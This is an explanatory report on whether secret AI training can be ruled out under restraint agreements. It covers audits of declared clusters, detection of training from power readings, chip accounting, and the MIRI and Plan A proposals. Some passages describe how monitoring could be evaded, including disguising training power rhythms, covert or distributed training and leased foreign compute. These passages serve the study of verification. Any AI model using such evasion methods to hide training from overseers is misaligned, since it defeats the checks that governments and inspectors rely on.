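# Undeclared compute: can secret AI training be ruled out when a developer or nation claims restraint?

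## What checks on declared clusters can and cannot prove

Undeclared compute is processing capacity that could train an AI system but has not been reported to whoever checks a promise of restraint. The promise may come from a company that says it has slowed its most advanced work, or from a government that has agreed with others to keep training below some limit. Such promises are under discussion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development.

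A promise of restraint gives little assurance to a rival who cannot check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it behind. Inspectors naturally begin with the equipment a party has declared. Methods for examining that equipment are improving quickly, but they do not show whether the party also has undeclared equipment.

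### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

Large AI models run on specialised processors. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. A cluster is a set of these chips, often tens of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one task. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

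To train a model, a developer passes huge quantities of text or other data through it and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers inside it (its weights) to improve its predictions. The whole process, called a training run, usually takes months. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who counts racks can estimate a cluster's computing capacity but can't tell whether it is being used for training or inference.

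The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP, and the total follows from four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs.

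A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers can use for much of training. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 20,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 62 million seconds. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth as much.

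More chips would shorten the training time, so 80,000 H100s would finish the same run in six months. The H100 works at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, which would turn the two years into four, so an inspector who converts a chip count into a limit on training has to know which number format the calculation assumes.

Fleets mix chips from different makers and generations, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, so analysts can reasonably reach different totals for the same building.

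### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a company declares three clusters totaling 200,000 H100e and says they only serve customers. An inspector can ask about the declaration's correctness, meaning whether the clusters are that size and do only that work. The inspector can also ask whether a fourth cluster exists. This second question is about completeness, a term already used in nuclear inspections for whether a declaration includes everything it should.

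Baker and colleagues, who took a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency as their starting point, divide the work into four subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the inspector must establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of compute happened as declared | The log describes customer service, but the chips were training a model |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | A developer openly declares a run that lacks a required approval |
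| 2.A | Declared clusters did nothing beyond the declared uses | A training job runs on a declared cluster and appears in no log |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | A separate data centre, or an unreported cluster inside a known one |

Only 2.B concerns chips outside the declaration. It covers large collections of chips, whether they are at a single site or spread over many. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and the concern is their use over several months. By the formula above, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the definition includes projects far smaller than the two-year example.

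Baker and colleagues treat the detection probability of the whole system as roughly that of the weakest of its four subgoals, because someone who wants to break the rules will choose the place where discovery is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations under 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but 10% under 2.B, the whole system catches about 10%, and raising the 95% to 99% would not change that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is approximate, because a party could combine smaller violations under several subgoals. They suggest setting each subgoal's threshold lower to leave a margin for this.

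Other writers make nearly the same distinction. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates the compute that auditors can see from uses hidden outside their view. Engineers tend to work on only one of the two problems. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and test it. They describe undeclared compute as "fully outside" their scope, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the device as a complete solution.

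### How good the checks on declared clusters are becoming

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its split between training and inference among the properties that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Two recent pieces of work illustrate the progress on such checks, one based on records and one on physics.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), along with details such as who started it, the type of chip and the model or data involved. The company would then convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify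 the figures. In the paper's invented example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute before a slowdown to 20% after it, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that is a share of total compute, it amounts to 60,000 H100e for a company with a million, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in eight months on the assumptions used above. The proposal is also new, and in the version on their blog, Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

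With physical measurement, the inspector does not have to trust the company's logs. It would suit a pause that lets clusters keep serving existing models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls the checks for such a pause inference-only verification and contrasts them with training verification, which would check that training runs stay within agreed limits and is arguably harder.

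Training and inference use power differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because updating the model's weights requires a second pass through the calculation, with twice the work of the first. Power use also rises and falls during training, as chips compute hard on a batch of data and then draw less power while they exchange results. In a large run, thousands of chips do this in step, about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B caused swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre. Inference has no such shared cycle, because separate requests need not wait for one another.

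In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a power meter on the building's supply was enough to detect that rhythm. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it calculates how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the rest. The rhythm of a real run drifts, for instance when chips overheat or a network link slows, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The program therefore follows the frequency from slice to slice and looks for the path with the highest score, which is the total signal strength along the path minus a penalty for each jump in frequency. A high score means that the readings contain a sustained rhythm whose frequency changes only slowly. The technique comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

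When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of honest cases. A meter that takes two readings a second is sufficient. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one seriously weakened the test, and its strongest form concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day of readings, however, the test detected 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. For nearly all of the other 13%, watching for longer with the same test would not have helped. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same model quality by 93%.

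These results are good, but the power readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, which is a large caveat. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and they had to devise the inference half of the model themselves. The method also detects a regular schedule whatever its cause, so some honest work with a similar cycle would trigger it. Gargiulo and Kulp, whom Kimpson and colleagues cite, tested real hardware at a smaller scale. They used a current probe on a GPU's power cables and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy.

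None of these checks is ready for use in a treaty today. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that checks on declared clusters will become very good. It is harder to say how much an inspector could conclude from them.

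### Why a clean audit barely changes the odds

Suppose an inspector thinks, before any audit, that there is a 10% chance of a covert project, meaning an organised effort to train AI on undeclared compute in breach of the promise. The audit covers only the declared clusters. If the party is honest, the audit comes out clean 99 times in 100 and raises a false alarm once. If the party has a covert project elsewhere, the audit still comes out clean perhaps 97 times in 100, because the declared clusters are doing exactly what the party claims. The rate is slightly lower because the party may slip up, for example by leaving a stray file from the other site.

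Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on the inspector's belief:

**odds after the audit = odds before × (chance of a clean audit with a covert project ÷ chance of a clean audit without one)**

The prior odds of a covert project are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 0.97 ÷ 0.99 lowers the probability only slightly, from 10% to 9.8%.

Suppose the inspector also starts with a 10% suspicion of forbidden training inside the declared clusters, where the audit would catch it 95% of the time. A clean result then has a 5% chance if the party is cheating and a 99% chance if it is not, so it lowers the probability of cheating there from 10% to about 0.6%. This nearly settles the question for the declared clusters, but the probability of forbidden training at other sites is still 9.8%. A better power meter would lower only the 0.6%.

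The figures are invented, but the conclusion depends only on a clean audit being about equally likely with and without a covert project. An audit that looks beyond the machines can partly avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues note that staff interviews and whistleblower programmes can help with all four subgoals, including 2.B, since people who work on declared clusters may know about others. Good checks also limit what a party can do with a secretly trained model. If inspectors can establish where every model on the declared clusters came from, the party cannot run the secret one there without explaining its origin, so it needs enough undeclared chips to run the model as well as train it.

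A declared total can, however, help reveal undeclared chips if an inspector can compare it with an independent count of the chips the party has obtained. If sales records show deliveries of 500,000 H100e and the party declares 480,000, then 20,000 are missing, as many as in the two-year example. The audit confirms the declared total, but the delivery count must be accurate too. If that count could be wrong by 50,000 in either direction, a gap of 20,000 is little evidence of undeclared chips.

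### Hidden, leased and foreign compute

A party with a covert project can get compute by hiding chips of its own, leasing chips from someone else or using chips in another country. These routes overlap, since a leased cluster may well be a foreign one, and they look different for a company than for a state.

Hiding chips is hard for a company because its suppliers have sales records, its accountants see the spending, its employees can go to a regulator, and its government can search the premises. A state that breaks an agreement faces much weaker checks at home, because it has power over the suppliers, the electricity grid and the people who might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore treat protecting whistleblowers from state suppression as a separate design problem. An inspector checking a state depends more on what outsiders can observe and on access rights the state accepted in advance.

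Leasing is easier for a company, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that there is a market for spare capacity. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can drift into using it without deliberate deception. The company may not lease any chips at all. AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that produces training data with its own AI systems and sends it to the company, and suggests that companies agree not to buy such data. A lease involves a provider as well as a customer, which helps the inspector. Baker and colleagues propose that cloud providers and host governments should have a duty to report violations, so that those who stayed silent would appear complicit. When the customer is a state, this works only if the provider knows whom it is serving and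 the provider's own government cooperates.

An auditor with authority in a company's home country may have no right to enter its clusters abroad, although the parent company can still be made to account for what it owns. For an agreement between states, it matters which countries have joined. Any country that hosts large amounts of compute could misuse it or rent it to a party to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues want commitments from all such countries. They suggest that export controls and energy policy could help keep AI chips concentrated in cooperative countries.

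## Three views on whether hidden training can be ruled out

Checks on declared clusters reveal little about undeclared ones, so a government considering limits on AI has to judge how much compute a rival could hide and what the rival could do with it. AI went to the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In November they agreed on human control of military AI, although Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

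There are roughly three views on hidden compute. Some people think it makes restraint unverifiable, so that slowing down rewards whoever cheats. Others think governments can keep the amount very small by controlling the chips. Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026, assumes some chips will stay hidden and aims to keep declared projects so far ahead that the hidden chips matter little.

### Restraint rewards the cheater

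In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying that AI labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, backs a pause only if it includes a verifiable global freeze that covers China. He warns against a delay by the United States alone.

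None of these remarks is specifically about hidden chips. But if a rival can hide enough chips, nobody can meet Amodei's condition, and his position becomes much the same as Johnson's.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, has written out the full objection in order to answer it. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The objection it describes is that China always breaks its word, would sign an agreement and then start a covert project, and "you wouldn’t be able to catch it". The reasoning runs as follows:

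1. Restraint is rational for a country only if it has enough confidence that its rival is restrained too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, starts from this premise, though she goes on to argue that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust.
2. A rival can sign, open its declared clusters to inspectors and carry on with chips that the inspectors know nothing about.
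3. Leads in AI are short, so the rival would not have to hide for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.
4. The country that keeps its promise therefore falls behind the one that breaks it. Each government can foresee this, which gives it a reason to cheat first or refuse to sign.

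The argument applies to the United States as well as China. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and favour an agreement, expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. American proposals for restraint also look suspect to Beijing. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down, but he also asked Washington to deny China powerful chips, pursue smugglers and curb the remote use of data centres abroad. These measures would reduce the undeclared compute available to China, but they also drew a hostile response from its commerce ministry, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Researchers from the two countries do work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, for example, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore the potential and limits of cooperation on verification.

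The weak point of the argument is the inference that hidden chips would lead to a lost race. A country with 500 undeclared chips has cheated, but it is unlikely to overtake anyone. The argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much compute could stay hidden and how much training it would support.

Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Suppose a government thinks a covert project has a 3% chance of succeeding, and considers that outcome as bad as a catastrophe caused by an open race. It should sign the agreement if it thinks the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but refuse if it thinks the risk is 1%. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts about hidden chips and still disagree about whether to slow down.

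### Controlling the chips

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 paper contains a full draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either country could veto the coalition's decisions. The draft focuses on chips because they are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development needs thousands of them.

Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since some owners would refuse and the others would not believe one another. They instead propose giving each country 120 days to find every cluster above a small size on its territory, register it and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and each country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice.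 A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft, with one later amendment, sets these limits:

| Limit | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Any larger cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
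| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs advance approval and monitoring | About a week on 16 H100s at full speed |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training above this for models that predate the agreement | About ten weeks on the same chips |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this at all, apart from special exemptions | About two years on the same chips |

The cluster limit makes the training limits harder to break. Someone with 16 H100s and no inspector would need to run them for two years at full speed, or about five years at 40% utilisation, to break the 10^24 ban. Joining several such clusters would not be a legal way around the limit, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. Ordinary households would not be affected, since MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the capacity of one H100 at 3 to 10 times that of most consumer PC hardware.

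The amendment concerns memory and came out of MIRI's research on training spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the original definition counted only processing speed, which left a loophole for such training. The new figure of 1,280 GB is the memory of 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it this low partly as a buffer, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

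New chips should be easier to control than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. MIRI suggests that inspectors could install cameras in factories and count components at each stage of production to make sure every finished chip goes to a declared site. It acknowledges that China is building its own supply chain.

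### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Even complete control of chips would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cluster size above which inspectors must monitor would have to drop from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

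The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine verification. For approved training above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an official list, and inspectors would check their code. Finding an unknown technique there would be evidence of forbidden research. A covert project also could not test its ideas at scale on monitored chips.

The restriction on research is the least finished part of the plan, and MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. Chip controls alone would not be enough. MIRI cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Monitoring researchers might help. In its reply to the cheating objection, MIRI roughly guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic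 progress would slow to perhaps a third of its present rate.

That guess assumes humans do most of the research. MIRI warned that verification would become harder once AI systems could do research, and they now do a growing share of it at the leading labs. Inspectors can interview human researchers or watch where they work, but they can't do this with copies of an AI research system running on undeclared chips. Those copies do still need compute.

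### What would remain hidden

In its reply to the cheating objection, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold for banned training in about three days, and 500,000 would pass it in less than an hour and a half. On this guess, the agreement could not make a forbidden training run physically impossible, and its success would depend on whether the unmonitored chips were enough to build superintelligence.

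MIRI is optimistic that hidden chips would not be enough for a covert training project. It expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, though it knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail. Its proposed research ban would also keep a covert project from getting better algorithms from outside.

Punishment would add to the deterrent. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. MIRI thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would spend billions on better verification and accept intrusive inspections. MIRI also argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter or detect dangerous projects in countries that stay outside it.

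Much therefore depends on leaders sharing MIRI's fear. A government that sees superintelligence mainly as a source of power has less reason to comply or to risk a war over someone else's violation. MIRI also leaves open a practical problem, which is that if all frontier work stops, nobody outside a covert project knows what a given number of chips can achieve. An international authority could find out by running a closely supervised "shadow" project on the same amount of compute, but that would involve some of the work the agreement exists to prevent.

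### Keeping declared projects far ahead

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the declared projects keep going, and decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan begins with much the same search for chips as the MIRI draft. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

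From the early 2030s, existing companies would train stronger models in these data centres, below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies would pause at about the level of top human geniuses. Very large numbers of these systems would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, before anyone built something smarter.

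Most of the gains would come from more compute, while regulators held back new algorithms. The reason has to do with what a covert project can copy. As a rough approximation:

**effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms**

Suppose declared projects have 1,000 units of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and a covert project has 1. If both adopt a new algorithm that doubles efficiency, they have 2,000 and 2. The declared projects are still a thousand times ahead, but the covert project now needs half as much compute to reach any fixed level of danger. If the declared projects double their chips instead, the figures are 2,000 and 1, so their lead doubles and the covert project gets no closer to that level.

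Plan A has a particular reason to prefer chips. It would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders could judge whether regulators were doing their job. A covert project could read that research too, so its disadvantage would have to come mainly from having less compute and from lacking whatever the declared projects could keep secret, such as model weights.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project using the untraced 1.5% could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade, so there is still a deadline. *Introducing Plan A* gives other reasons for haste. Chips and algorithms improve, which makes a small hidden stock more useful over time, and agreements between rivals tend to break down. Its examples are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted decades before they lapsed, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely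 two years.

### A lead in proportion or a limit in absolute terms

Scher and colleagues had already written that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". Plan A's defenders put more weight on proportion, arguing that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage when declared compute is vast. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 100,000 would be one part in 2,000, and that share would shrink quickly afterwards.

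The same 100,000 chips could matter greatly if governments had dismantled the chip industry and stopped declared work. Negotiations over how to restart AI development might take years, while the covert project slowly improved its algorithms and eventually got ahead of everyone. The MIRI draft is less drastic, because it lets declared chips run existing models and allows chip production to continue under supervision. But it caps lawful training at 10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would exceed in about seven hours. A covert project of that size could therefore train larger models than anyone who obeyed the rules.

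Critics of this comparison reasonably reply that a secretly built AI needs physical resources to act. In a world with few chips and robots, its owner would have to build factories and data centres, which others would notice and could attack. In the world of Plan A, the owner might only need to take over some of the enormous clusters and robot workforces that already exist. A large declared economy therefore reduces a covert project's relative strength but gives it more to seize. The AI Futures Project does not consider the matter settled. Its scenario includes a long shutdown, called Plan S, which it says "might even be better than Plan A".

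### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*: while Plan A holds off an intelligence explosion, it accumulates compute that would make the explosion faster if the deal collapsed. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI research, and the improved systems speed it up further. Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study it.

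His calculation uses the plan's own figures. Total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also immediately adopt all the published techniques that regulators had banned.

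How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson grants that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster would add little harm. But if AI would otherwise have developed without an explosion, with a 10% risk of extinction, the extra compute could create a new danger.

In the dry tinder case, most of the danger lies in declared data centres, and inspectors have days or hours, rather than months, to detect misuse. Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter test needed a full day of readings against the most effective disguise, which would be too slow if an explosion took only a day.

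The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. Nearly all of each country's data centres would be within the other's reach, with American ones in a place such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a place such as Canada. Chips would also need regular coded permission from the other side to keep running. A country that detected a violation could destroy the violator's data centres or withhold permission.

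Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and respond quickly enough, but he is most worried that it would choose not to respond. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, whereas this plan requires a country to attack despite that fear. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres while expecting to lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild. Davidson suggests that governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would need no human approval to strike.

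A critic of the plan argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that radar can show missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree for a long time over whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critic adds that a country might use the power of destruction for a purpose unrelated to AI safety.

Davidson tentatively prefers the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop adding compute and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That would leave less potential for a sudden jump in capabilities. But software leaks far more easily than hardware, and each leaked improvement would make hidden chips more powerful. He suggests tightening security and favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale or on the specialised hardware of legitimate projects. He is unsure which approach is safer, but argues that governments could start with software and add compute later,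 whereas they would find it hard to destroy data centres once built.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the objection in its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, and says that a version that limits compute might be easier to enforce. It also says that its modelling of covert projects is uncertain and that members of its team have different intuitions.

### The facts in dispute

MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e of chips are missing, or would be after a determined search. A number at the low end would considerably strengthen the case for chip control, while one well above the high end would support those who think restraint can't be verified. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips as long as declared compute keeps growing.

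Inspectors looking for chips that are missing from records would probably find a hidden site with 100,000 chips more easily than one with 1,000, because smaller facilities are harder to detect from outside. It then matters whether a developer can train one large model across many small sites, or on rented and foreign chips that no declaration covers.

How much a covert project could achieve with its chips depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many of those improvements reach it. Some critics of Plan A expect researchers to discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they are right, both the MIRI cluster limit and Plan A's lead in compute would lose most of their value. If progress continues to need large amounts of compute, a covert project might take many years, and inspectors would have much longer to find it.

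## How many AI chips are unaccounted for

MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, a fiftyfold range. An inspector can try to narrow that range through chip accounting, which compares the chips delivered with the chips declared. Because chip accounting starts from the factories, it can reveal that chips are missing even if no one has found a hidden building.

### Counting by subtraction

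The basic sum is short:

**unexplained chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips retired or broken**

Suppose chipmakers' records show deliveries of 1,000,000 H100e to a country. Owners there declare 930,000, and inspectors have certified that another 40,000 are broken or scrapped. That leaves 30,000 H100e unexplained, which is the most that could be hidden in the country if the figures are right. The hidden stock may be much smaller, because some of the 30,000 could be sitting in a warehouse or have been scrapped without paperwork.

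But if the delivery count could be off by 10,000 chips (1%) in either direction and the scrap count by 5,000, the true remainder is between 15,000 and 45,000, and a cautious inspector has to plan for 45,000. The delivery error alone could change the estimated remainder by a third.

Smuggling makes a count of one country's chips less reliable, because the country can receive chips that the maker's records assign to somewhere else. It affects a worldwide count less. A server secretly moved from Malaysia to China is still missing in Malaysia, and inspectors can notice this if they have the right to check owners there too.

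### A short supply chain

Chip accounting is feasible because so few firms can make the parts. An AI chip combines a processor, which engineers call logic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A further process, advanced packaging, joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, name the firms that dominate each step:

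| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone |
| Making advanced logic | TSMC, for almost all of it |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging for frontier AI chips | Mostly TSMC, with no alternative at similar scale or yield |

An inspector can check the steps in chip production against one another. Suppose each chip of a given design uses six stacks of memory, and the memory makers have shipped 6.3 million stacks for it. If the packaging plant reports one million finished chips, those account for 6 million stacks. The other 300,000 would be enough for 50,000 more chips, so the inspector would ask to see the spare and faulty stacks. False records at one firm would therefore conflict with honest records at another, often in a different country.

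Koopmanschap and Barten consider this regime technically sufficient for new chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because only a handful of plants make the chips. Their paper covers technical feasibility, not law or commerce, so it doesn't address whether governments would agree to that.

### What public data can trace

The best public approximation to such an account comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each large designer has sold, mainly from revenue, average prices and company statements. Its *AI Chip Owners* estimates how those chips are divided among buyers.

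Nvidia's chips are the hardest to trace to their owners because the company has many customers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this share among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies.

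Epoch AI could estimate how many GPUs CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had from its electricity capacity. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the power that each type of chip needs to calculate that this would support about 497,000 GPUs. Renting them out should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. An official inspector could cross-check chip owners in the same way, with better data.

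Koopmanschap and Barten took these totals from the version available in mid-2026:

| Owner | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All | 20.2 million | |

They call the units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100 equivalents. The data run to the end of 2025, when the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI. That analysis still used the same data at the end of November 2026.

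Epoch AI lists the holders of the 3.36 million H100e under "other" as smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories, so these chips are not missing. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

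That figure is a judgement, and it covers only who owns the chips. An inspector would need to know which country a chip is in and who is using it. Epoch AI does not track the country, and it counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, whoever is using it.

### Where the errors enter

Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals typically extend to a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, and its corrections have been large. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed volumes. In April it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This error had inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%, which is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain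 unaccounted for.

Timing causes errors too. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its designer books the revenue, which can be months before the chip is running. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Several million H100e were therefore in transit, at server assemblers or in unfinished data centres, and an inspector who counted only running chips would find a large but innocent shortfall. Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at that time, is not included in the ownership totals.

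Retired chips introduce a smaller error for now. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that most chips are recent. Retired chips would matter more under an agreement, because a chip that its owner reports as broken is permanently removed from the count. The MIRI draft addresses this with a rule on certifying destruction. Epoch AI also leaves out chips from smaller designers.

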